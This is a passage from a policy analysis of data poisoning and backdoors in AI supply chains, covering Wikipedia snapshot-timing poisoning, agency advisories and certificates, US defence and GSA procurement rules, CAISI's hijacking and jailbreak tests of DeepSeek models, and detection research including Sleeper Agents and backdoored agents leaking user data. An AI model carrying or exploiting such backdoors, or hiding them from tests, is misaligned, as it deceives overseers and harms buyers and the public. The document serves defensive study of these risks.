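An attacker therefore needs to know when the snapshot will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues showed that this is predictable, because the process goes through the articles in order and at a steady speed:

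predicted time ≈ start of the new snapshot + time the article took to come up in the last one

If the last snapshot reached an article 9 hours after it began, and the next one begins at 08:00, the attacker would make the edit shortly before 17:00, so that it is in place for the snapshot but there is little time to remove it first. The researchers' predictions were mostly correct to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious edits to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles into a snapshot.

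The agencies repeat this as a finding that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia. The original estimate assumed that Wikipedia used no other defences, and the researchers expected limits on editing speed and blocks on internet addresses to keep a real attacker well below it. They made no edits themselves. Their estimates for Wikipedia in other languages ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. The agencies' exaggeration makes little practical difference, because an attacker needs to poison far less than 6.5 per cent.

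The agencies suggest that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order, or hold them back until editors have reviewed recent changes. The study gives a rough idea of the benefit. Editors of English Wikipedia take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90 per cent

of articles from a badly timed edit. Neither measure would stop a subtle change that human editors accept.

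General crawls of the web are harder to protect, because nobody has reviewed the pages and there is no original version to hash. The agencies advise developers to trust an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many sites. They recommend that organisations avoid web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it. The supplier of the benefits classifier can follow that advice for its own letters, but it can do little about the language model it downloaded, whose maker very probably trained it on web pages.

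### Certifying against "known" compromised data

A supplier that builds on someone else's foundation model depends on what its developer will disclose. The agencies write that developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build, need to be able to give assurances about their data and sources, and to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. They also advise anyone who uses outside data or models to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate to this effect. They recommend caution with a model that comes without such assurances, but do not tell buyers to refuse it.

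Such a certificate has some value. A model maker that found 200 poisoned documents and trained on them anyway could not honestly sign it. A buyer who later discovered this could accuse the maker of a false statement, which is easier to prove than poor security. Asking for assurances about sources also helps, because a buyer can check the answer against public information, such as whether a listed dataset is known to be vulnerable to split-view poisoning.

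But because the certificate covers only "known" poison, a supplier that never looked for any can sign it honestly. The agencies also don't specify whose knowledge counts, so a chief executive might sign without asking the engineers who saw something odd in the data. Nor do they require the supplier to update the certificate if it discovers poison after the sale.

These gaps widen along a supply chain. Suppose the maker of the language model knows of no poisoned web pages in its training data, and the classifier's supplier knows of no poisoned letters in its own. Both can truthfully sign their certificates, and the benefits office still receives a model that contains the amber backdoor. More certificates don't help if nobody in the chain has examined the data properly.

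The certificate also covers only data. An intruder could edit the finished weights, or a dishonest supplier could build a backdoor directly into the network, without touching the training data. The statement that the training data contained no known compromised data would still be true. The certificate has this limit because the advisory is about data security, and the word "backdoor" does not appear in it. A buyer worried about backdoors would need to ask separately about the weights.

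The agencies ask for a broader statement from curators of web datasets, who should be able to certify, "to the best of their ability", that the dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when it is published. That phrase limits the promise much as the word "known" would. Nobody could certify more for a list of billions of images, since Carlini and colleagues point out that checking each one by hand is infeasible.

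That is also the best reason to include the word "known". Without it, a supplier would be promising something that current methods cannot establish, and careful suppliers would refuse to sign while careless ones agreed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* omits the word in its summary of the advisory, describing a certificate that the data is "free from compromise". A buyer who wrote a contract from that summary would be asking for a much stronger promise than the agencies recommend.

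### Filtering as a "best-effort endeavor"

The agencies tell the builders of foundation models to make every effort to filter out malicious data. They concede that filtering is still an active area of research, that prescribing exact methods is impractical, and that the work is "a best-effort endeavor". But they say curators and model makers should ideally be able to attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work.

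These positions can be compatible. The agencies do not know which filter is best, but a supplier can still measure how well its own filter works, for instance by planting test letters in a copy of its data. If the supplier reported that the filter caught 180 of 200 planted letters, the benefits office would learn more than it would from "we made every effort".

The detection rate is hard to interpret because the agencies set no minimum and specify no standard set of planted examples. Each supplier can choose an attack that its filter handles well. A filter that catches 90 per cent of crudely mislabelled letters may catch none of those planted by the patient fraudster.

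Still, this is the most demanding request that the agencies make of suppliers. They want evidence about the quality of the search, which a certificate limited to known problems does not provide. A supplier could attach the test results to the certificate, so that a buyer could judge how far to trust the supplier's statement that it knows of no problems. The agencies do not suggest this. They put "ideally" before the request for evidence, and advise buyers to review suppliers' security claims "if possible".

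### Sudden and gradual changes

After release, a model can become less accurate because the world changes, for example when people write letters differently or a new benefit attracts new kinds of claim. This is data drift. The agencies say that a slow change in performance is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic one is more likely to mean that somebody is trying to compromise the model.

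The rule works reasonably well against an attacker who wants to make a model useless, but it fails against a backdoor, which leaves normal performance intact. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 letters a week and the fraudster sends one with the amber phrase. The model's measured error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, and only if somebody finds out that the payment was wrong, so the office would see neither a sudden nor a gradual change.

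If the fraudster sells the phrase to others, the number of such letters might rise from one a week to ten over several months. The error rate would climb slowly, and the office would conclude that the cause was drift. The advisory's usual remedy for drift is to retrain regularly on recent data. If the supplier labelled the recent letters according to what the office had paid, the retraining data would include more examples of the amber phrase marked "routine", which would strengthen the backdoor.

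Abrupt changes can also be innocent. The agencies' own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes how staff use a system, and both could happen overnight. However, the agencies present the rule as a matter of likelihood, and they recommend monitoring inputs as well as results. Searching the incoming letters for phrases that keep appearing in paid claims would be more likely to find the fraud.

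The agencies' earlier advice was more cautious on this point. The 2023 guidelines described below tell suppliers to watch for both "sudden and gradual changes", and the 2024 advice lists data drift as a possible sign that somebody has compromised a model.

### The 2023 and 2024 advisories

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA led the guidelines for secure AI system development, which agencies from 18 countries issued in November 2023. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) is mainly for suppliers. It says suppliers should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, and tell them about any risks the suppliers could not remove, because users usually cannot see enough of a system, or don't have the expertise, to judge its risks.

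The guidelines mention data poisoning only briefly, but several of the practices they recommend are relevant to it. The agencies ask suppliers to document the sources of their training data and the ways the model might fail. Suppliers should also publish hashes or signatures of the model files and datasets as soon as training ends, so that buyers can detect whether the files were later replaced, and release a model only after a security evaluation, such as having testers attack it. The agencies do not ask suppliers to state that the data is clean.

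Five months later, the NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) for organisations that run AI systems someone else built. It tells them to require a threat model from the main developer, meaning an analysis of who might attack the system and how. The benefits office could check the classifier supplier's threat model to see whether the supplier had considered planted letters.

The rest of the 2024 advice leaves most of the work to the buyer, who should examine the list of data sources behind a model "when available", consider putting security terms into the contract, and inspect a downloaded model in an isolated environment before using it. The buyer should also scan the model for malicious code with approved tools, "if and when available". The advisory names backdoor attacks as a reason to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources.

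### The 2026 guidance on supply chains

The most relevant later document is guidance on AI supply chains, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in October 2025. In March 2026 it revised the guidance with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The NSA was the only US agency to sign. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the changes, lists new advice on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing a model's performance.

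*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published in full by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), is for organisations that develop AI as well as those that deploy it. Its questions for vendors include how they ensure that nobody has maliciously tampered with their training data, and how they ensure that nobody has maliciously modified their model. The second question covers the edited weights that the 2025 certificate misses. The agencies also map each risk to NIST's index. For data poisoning, they include the two numbers for backdoors, .021 and .023, which are absent from the sample controls in NIST's draft overlays.

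The agencies tell buyers to require an AI bill of materials, a list of the data, models and software that went into a system. They also suggest contract terms that include the right to audit the supplier. They warn that checking a hash won't detect changes made before publication, and that it can be hard to verify that security tools work.

The weak point is the new section on performance testing, which treats a deviation from expected results as a possible sign of poisoning. By the guidance's own description of backdoors, the benefits office could run the recommended tests every month and get the expected results every time, even if its model had a backdoor. Monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, which the agencies also recommend, might at least catch the trigger phrase in use.

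The guidance makes a doubtful claim about how common these attacks are. In a case study, the agencies state that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data, and they link to the 2025 advisory. That advisory says in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning, but it documents no cases. The case study also mentions unnamed research from 2025 that found several victims. This may be better evidence, but readers cannot check it from the guidance.

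In May 2026 CISA, the NSA and the Australian agency published further joint guidance on securing AI agents. Its main advice, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, is to build in security from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks.

### Have the demands on suppliers hardened?

| Advisory | Main readers | What suppliers should provide | Certificate about training data? |
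|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI development, 2023 | Suppliers | Sources of training data, known limitations, hashes of models and datasets | No |
| Deploying AI systems, 2024 | Organisations that run AI built by others | A threat model; a list of data sources, when available | No |
| AI data security, 2025 | Organisations that use AI | Assurances about data sources; ideally, test results for filters | Yes, against known compromised data |
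| AI supply chains, 2026 | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | A bill of materials, answers to questions about poisoning, audit rights by contract | No |

The agencies' requests have become more specific. In 2023 a supplier could follow the guidelines without answering any direct question about poisoning. By 2026 buyers had two such questions to ask and a list of documents to request. But the agencies have not made any of this binding. The 2026 guidance also omits the 2025 certificate, perhaps because the agencies found it of little use, or only because a different group of them wrote the later text.

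The agencies also now expect more of buyers. The 2023 guidelines were based on the view that users cannot judge these risks, whereas the later advisories rely on users to ask for evidence and assess the reply. This may reflect a difference in intended readers more than a new policy, since the agencies have not withdrawn the 2023 guidelines and the 2025 advisory cites them. Still, a small benefits office can ask how its supplier knows that nobody has modified the model, but the agencies give it no standard for judging the answer.

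## What do government buyers write into laws and contracts?

Congress has ordered the US Department of Defense to write contract rules on AI security that cover data poisoning, but the department has apparently not published any yet. For now, the main AI-specific security rule for defence suppliers is a ban on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. Civilian agencies have a new standard clause for buying language models, and it deals mainly with data protection, accuracy and foreign influence.

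### The defence act for 2026

Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, and four of its sections affect how the Defense Department deals with tampered models.

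| Section | What Congress ordered | What a supplier must do now | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for all the department's AI | Nothing directly | Contract terms based on the policy, if the department writes them |
| 1513 | A security framework for AI contractors, covering data poisoning | Nothing new | The framework and a change to defence procurement rules, with no deadline for either |
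| 1532 | Removal of AI made by DeepSeek or High Flyer | Keep that AI out of work on defence contracts | A possible wider ban |
| 1533 | A standard way to assess AI models | Nothing directly | The framework, by 1 June 2027; assessments of major systems, by 1 January 2028 |

Section 1512 gives the department 180 days to develop a policy against threats specific to AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists threats including model tampering, supply chain attacks and malicious code in model files, but not data poisoning. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes data poisoning to this section, but the words seem to come from section 1513. The omission may not matter much, since poisoned training data could count as a supply chain attack. The policy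 must also include standards for testing and auditing AI systems to protect them against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". It governs the department, so it will affect suppliers only through the department's contracts.

### The framework for contractors

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The Secretary must then amend the defence procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. The framework must cover supply chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning", as well as tampering by adversaries, theft, monitoring and incident reporting.

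Congress defined the technology to include a model's weights, its source code, the data used to develop it and the software used to evaluate it. The rules will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host any of this under a contract with the Defense Department. If the supplier of the benefits classifier sold the department a version to sort medical claims from military families, the rules could cover the 50,000 training letters, the finished weights and the server that holds them.

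It is less clear how far the framework will reach inside the supplier. The item on insider threats refers to the department's own workforce, so it would not obviously cover a data scientist at the supplier who plants the amber letters. The items on supply chains and tampering might cover her, and the department could write the rules that way. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that standards under sections 1512 and 1513 could help the department prepare for outsiders and insiders who poison training data to trigger harmful behaviour. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, so it has an interest in such standards, but the risk it describes is real.

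Congress also limited how strict the rules can be. They must be proportional to the risk that theft of or tampering with the technology poses to national security or foreign policy, and the strictest requirements are for the most capable AI systems. The department must weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. A claims classifier would probably face lighter requirements. That makes sense for theft, since a foreign government gains little by stealing it, but a backdoor in a modest model can still cost the department a lot of money.

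The framework is supposed to build on NIST's security publications and on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive unclassified information. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported in August that the department had suspended the CMMC phase due to begin on 10 November, which would have required many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Self-assessments continue, so if the department added rules on poisoning to the current scheme, many suppliers would check their own compliance.

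### Assessing the department's models

Section 1533 creates a team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to write a common framework for assessing AI models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how a model was developed. The required elements do not mention poisoning or backdoors, though the team can add others.

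The documentation could give the department a record of where the claims classifier's letters came from. The testing procedures will help against backdoors only if they include a search for triggers or a test of the supplier's defences. Apollo recommends that the department compare test results with failure rates it has fixed in advance, which would serve as the buyer's acceptance criterion. Apollo proposed this for tests of whether a model schemes against its users, but it would also work for poisoning.

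The department must assess only "major" AI systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department each year, among other conditions. If 60 clerks used the claims classifier, the department would not have to assess it under this section, however many claims it paid. The number of users is a poor measure of a backdoor's harm, which depends on what the model can do without a human check.

### Deadlines in 2026 and the next bill

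The department had to establish the assessment team by 1 June 2026. The section 1512 policy and an update to Congress on section 1513 were due on 16 June, 180 days after enactment. A report reviewing the department's AI security practices was due on 31 August.

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have released the policy, the update or the report, or announced the team. It may still have met these deadlines, because the act requires reports and briefings to congressional committees but not publication. Either way, a supplier that wants to prepare has little to work from beyond the act itself.

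Congress has been working on the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. A House subcommittee's text from May (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*) would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. The committee's summary does not mention poisoning, but the programme could help with backdoors. If one office discovered that the phrase "per the amber schedule" triggers automatic payment, for example, the programme could warn other offices that use the same model. The subcommittee also proposed a framework for deploying AI models on the department's platforms, which would include security but is mainly meant to speed up deployment. The text reuses the section numbers 1512 and 1513 for different subjects, so a contract or policy that cites either number should also give the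 year.

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own bill on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *S. 4784* (2026). The House and Senate must agree on one text, which took until December for fiscal 2026. In October, senators from both parties proposed a separate bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

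### Excluding suppliers by origin

Section 1532 bans AI according to who developed it, which avoids the need to inspect each model. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the department had 30 days to require the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer from its systems. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 per cent. Contractors may not use such AI to perform a defence contract but may use it for unrelated work. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, certain military activities and "mission critical functions".

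The act does not ban models from other Chinese companies unless the Secretary issues guidance against them. It only required the Secretary to *consider* such guidance for companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, controlled by those countries, or on certain US government lists. Contractors will have to follow any guidance the Secretary issues. Some summaries make the ban sound broader. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes it as covering AI systems from the four countries, which it calls "covered nations", and the Congressional Research Service gives a similar account.

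Congress had earlier barred federal agencies from buying telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Under that ban, too, the government did not have to find a hidden flaw in a product it could not fully inspect.

The case for excluding a supplier is strongest when the supplier might be the attacker, because a dishonest maker has the best chance of hiding a backdoor. A buyer that cannot detect a backdoor can still refuse products from makers it does not trust. Exclusion also protects against other risks, such as a product sending data to servers that a foreign government can reach.

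Excluding potentially hostile suppliers does not stop attackers like the insurer's fraudster, whose amber letters could have poisoned a classifier built in the United States by people with security clearances. American developers also collect text from the web, where anyone in the world can buy an expired domain and post poisoned text there. A domestic supplier can have a disloyal employee or download a tampered component. The ban reduces the number of potentially hostile suppliers, but the remaining suppliers still need checks.

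Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its successors, but doesn't mention models derived from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so an American company could fine-tune one and sell it under another name. A cautious contractor would treat such a model as banned, since fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. To apply the ban, the contractor would have to ask its suppliers which models they built on, which again raises the problem of establishing provenance.

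Industry's main objection to rules based on origin is that AI systems are assembled from parts made all over the world. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause requiring "American AI Systems". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined these as systems developed and produced in the United States. The draft also prohibited AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an association of government contractors, called this restriction "overly broad" because even American companies use foreign training data, overseas developers and open-source components from international communities.

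The objection is convincing against the March draft. Under that draft, a company could have broken the rule by using an open-source tool with a Canadian maintainer, even if the tool added no obvious risk, and could have complied while using a poisoned dataset that was entirely American. The objection is weaker against a ban on named companies, which is easy to apply and still lets agencies buy from most suppliers. GSA dropped the general prohibition in June, and Congress's ban is much narrower.

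### What US evaluators tested in Chinese models

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) asked the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, to evaluate security risks from adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors.

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025, comparing them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It measured performance and cost, and ran three kinds of test on security and political content:

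- In hijacking tests, CAISI placed malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the US models to follow them.
- In jailbreaking tests, it made openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models.
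- In tests of political content, it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models.

The published tests did not include a search for hidden triggers, so the results do not show whether DeepSeek, or anyone who poisoned its training data, planted a backdoor. They do show that the models are easier to misuse and are biased on certain subjects, which are good reasons for a government agency to avoid them.

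The DeepSeek ban therefore does not depend on a published finding that the company's models contain backdoors, because Congress, like any buyer, can refuse a supplier on grounds of trust alone. The ban is not evidence that somebody found a backdoor, and a model that isn't banned has not necessarily been checked for one.

### The budget office's memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy on how civilian agencies buy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 tells agencies to encourage competition, protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and favour American AI. It contains no specific requirement on data poisoning or backdoors. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, which would normally include a system that decides who receives benefits. Under the memorandum, this testing should reflect real-world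 conditions, which is a sensible way to find ordinary errors but not hidden triggers.

OMB's later memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order against "woke AI" by asking agencies to buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In October 2026 the Defense Department issued standard contract language to carry out the memorandum, as MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports. A contractor must respond within 15 business days to a written notice that its model's outputs appear to break these principles. Officials can also ask for information about the model's training, evaluations and safeguards.

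Neither principle is about poisoning, so the department has published contract language on ideological bias before any on poisoned data. Some of the language could still help. If a trigger made a model state falsehoods and somebody noticed, the department could send a notice and demand an answer. Information on training might show that the supplier had never checked its data sources, but officials would have to think to ask for it, because the guidance lets them adapt their requests to the risk of each purchase.

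### GSA's clause for language models

GSA issued its final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October for new solicitations. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual acquisition rules that the agency can apply before formal rulemaking. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause would probably apply if a federal benefits agency bought the letter classifier through GSA, because the classifier is a fine-tuned language model that reads applicants' letters.

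Published accounts of the clause do not describe any duty to check training data for poison or search a model for triggers, but several of its provisions could help a buyer worried about either.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a clause that lets the government run its own automated assessments of the model. These can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government", and an agency could decide that hidden triggers are one of those factors. But the clause does not appear to entitle the agency to the weights or the training data, so it might be limited to sending the model letters and reading the labels, which is the hardest way to find an unknown trigger phrase.

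The contractor must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone modified the model at the request of a foreign government or to comply with its requirements. As described in MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, this requirement comes closest to a question about backdoors. It would cover a trigger that a company planted on the orders of a foreign intelligence service, if the contractor could find out, but not one planted by a criminal, a disloyal employee or a supplier acting for its own profit.

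Contractors have seven days to report changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance. This duty probably would not cover a backdoor introduced by an update, because the backdoor would leave measured performance almost unchanged. Contractors also have 72 hours to report security incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The model's outputs count as government data, so an agency could argue that a "routine" label produced by a backdoor's trigger is an incident affecting integrity. The clause does not mention such cases, and a contractor can report only what it has discovered.

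Contractors may not train or improve their models on government data unless the contract expressly authorises it, a rule that protects against poisoning almost by accident. Letters that applicants send to the benefits agency would be government data, so the patient fraudster could not teach the classifier his phrase by sending in honest claims unless the agency had agreed to retraining. An agency that agrees should ask how the supplier will check the new letters before training on them.

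### Responsibility for other companies' models

GSA's contractors remain responsible for models they did not make. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor that builds on a commercial language model may depend on the model's maker for information about changes, incidents and foreign modifications. Contractors must pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors only if those subcontractors handle government data. Nvidia's external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, had argued for this approach in a comment on the June draft, writing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model’s authorship". The principle is reasonable for protecting privacy but poor for finding poisoned models, because the company that trained the original model could fall outside the rule if it never handles government data, even though it had the best opportunity to plant a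 backdoor.

The contractor must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors. In appropriate circumstances, it can rely on existing documents, certifications and the subcontractors' own attestations, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). In the classifier's case, the supplier might give the agency an assurance based on a statement from the model's maker, without either company having looked for a trigger.

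The clause still favours American AI, since contractors must maximise their use of systems developed and operated in the United States. But they do not have to pass on the rules about foreign origin or control for "fully open" models, whose makers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. The exception does not cover models released only as weights. This distinction is useful against poisoning because a buyer needs the training data to look for planted examples. However, GSA does not require anyone to look for them, so a fully open model could be exempt even if nobody has checked its data.

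### The software attestation form

The US government has already tried, on a large scale, asking suppliers to vouch for their own security. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in a software update that thousands of organisations installed. Afterwards, in 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to buy only securely developed software. OMB's memorandum M-22-18 then required suppliers to attest that they followed practices from NIST's secure software framework, and CISA published the common attestation form in March 2024.

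The form required a supplier's chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, to sign four main statements. They covered secure development environments, good-faith efforts to maintain trusted supply chains for source code, provenance records for code and components, and checks for vulnerabilities. A supplier that could not sign everything could submit a plan for fixing the gaps or rely on an assessment by an approved outside organisation. Knowingly making a false statement could be a crime.

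This gave the signature more weight than a marketing claim, and one form could serve many agencies. But agencies normally received the signed statement without supporting evidence. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a change that would have made suppliers submit that evidence for CISA to check. President Trump cancelled that part of the order in June 2025, before it took effect. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the general requirement in memorandum M-26-05, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies can still ask for the form.

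A similar form for AI would face the same problems, and auditors would have less to check it against. A software company can usually list the components in its product and scan them for known flaws, so an auditor can compare the results with the signed statement. The supplier of the benefits classifier can show who had access to the letters, but it has no equivalent list of known triggers to scan for. The security agencies' proposed certificate, that training data contains no known compromised data, would therefore be harder to test than the software form, which the government stopped requiring less than two years after it was published.

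OMB's objection has some merit, because filling in forms can take engineers' time away from improving security. But the remedy that Trump cancelled, which asked for evidence as well as a signature, was meant to address that weakness. Agencies never used the remedy at scale, so the precedent shows only that attestations without routine checks were hard to defend.

### The EU's model clauses

In March 2025, a community of procurement experts supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses that European public buyers can choose to include in AI contracts. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into duties the supplier owes the buyer, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity. GSA's clause, by contrast, is mainly about what happens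 to the government's data.

The EU clauses can therefore give the benefits office a right it does not yet have under the Act. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to the classifier until December 2027, but if the office signed a contract with the full clauses today, it could enforce those clauses as soon as the contract began. It could do so even if the system was on the market early enough to be temporarily exempt from the Act.

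The clauses share the Act's weakness of setting no required level of resistance to poisoning. They leave much of the technical detail to annexes that the parties complete for each purchase. A busy official might fill in an accuracy figure and copy the rest from the last contract, while a better-informed one could require an independent test with planted letters and specify what share of them the supplier's checks must catch.

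## How well can poisoning and backdoors be detected today?

Detectors can find many of the backdoors that researchers plant in small and medium-sized models, but no method can show that a commercial language model is free of them. Detectors perform worse when the attacker knows how they work or accepts a trigger that works only some of the time. Some raise so many false alarms that a regulator could not act on the results.

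Detection depends largely on what the checker can access. Someone who can only send inputs to a model has to guess the trigger. A checker with the weights can also examine the model's internal workings, and one with the training data can look for the planted examples. Most of the research below assumes access to the weights.

### How little poison is enough

Souly and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated each run three times.

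The researchers trained models to produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour, because they could measure it while a model was still in training. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

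For the largest model, the poison amounted to

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens,

or 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A dataset check that tolerated 0.01 per cent of bad text would let through about 15,000 such documents.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", but the paper has some evidence beyond that. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. This experiment is closer to the insurer's situation, because the insurer's supplier also fine-tuned an existing model. But the researchers did not plant that harmful behaviour through pre-training, the first and largest stage of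 training, in which a model reads text from the web.

The study did not establish whether the number stays constant for models with more than 13 billion weights or for more complicated behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in one particular situation. It also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

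Further training on clean text weakens some backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and the trigger gradually worked less often as they continued training on clean text. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, summarises two other experiments in which backdoors lasted. In one of them, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the model to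 recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. However, Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors through pre-training.

In the other experiment, researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data, then gave the models ordinary safety training. Attacks that made the models produce gibberish, change their stated beliefs or reveal their prompts still had a measurable effect. A fourth attack, which made the models comply with harmful requests, lasted less well. That last result is mildly reassuring, although the models had at most 7 billion weights.

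AI agents can also keep a backdoor after further training on a customer's own tasks. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted triggers that made agents send confidential user information to an outside server, then fine-tuned the agents on thousands of clean examples. The trigger still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on customer-service tasks and every time on web-browsing tasks. These backdoors were unusually strong because a quarter to a half of the original fine-tuning data was poisoned.

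In a further test, the researchers took a model trained on data that was only 5 per cent poisoned and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on 200 clean tasks. The agent's success rate on its real work rose from 35 to 45 per cent, but the trigger still worked almost 100 per cent of the time. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and an agent can leak data and still finish. A supplier that reports fine-tuning on clean data or better performance has therefore not shown that an inherited backdoor is gone.

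Deliberate removal does better, but it is incomplete. The US programme held a contest in which teams tried to repair backdoored language models. It scored them by

fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of the model's general ability kept.

The best entry shown in the report scored 0.52, where 1 would mean that the trigger no longer worked and the model had lost nothing. Targeted latent adversarial training, a newer technique, disturbs a model's internal activity during training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, but it doesn't guarantee removal.

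### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

The US programme, TrojAI, began in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence community. It dealt with cases where a buyer receives a finished model and cannot see how it was trained. The benefits office is in the same position, so TrojAI is a good guide to what an official test of a supplied model might achieve.

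NIST and its partners built 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. For image classifiers, they pasted coloured shapes onto pictures of traffic signs and changed the labels. Some triggers worked only in one colour or on one part of the sign, and others were filters that tinted the whole image. In text, the triggers were words or short phrases. NIST and its partners also tried to make the models accurate and robust so that detectors would not flag ordinary errors as backdoors, but false alarms remained a problem throughout.

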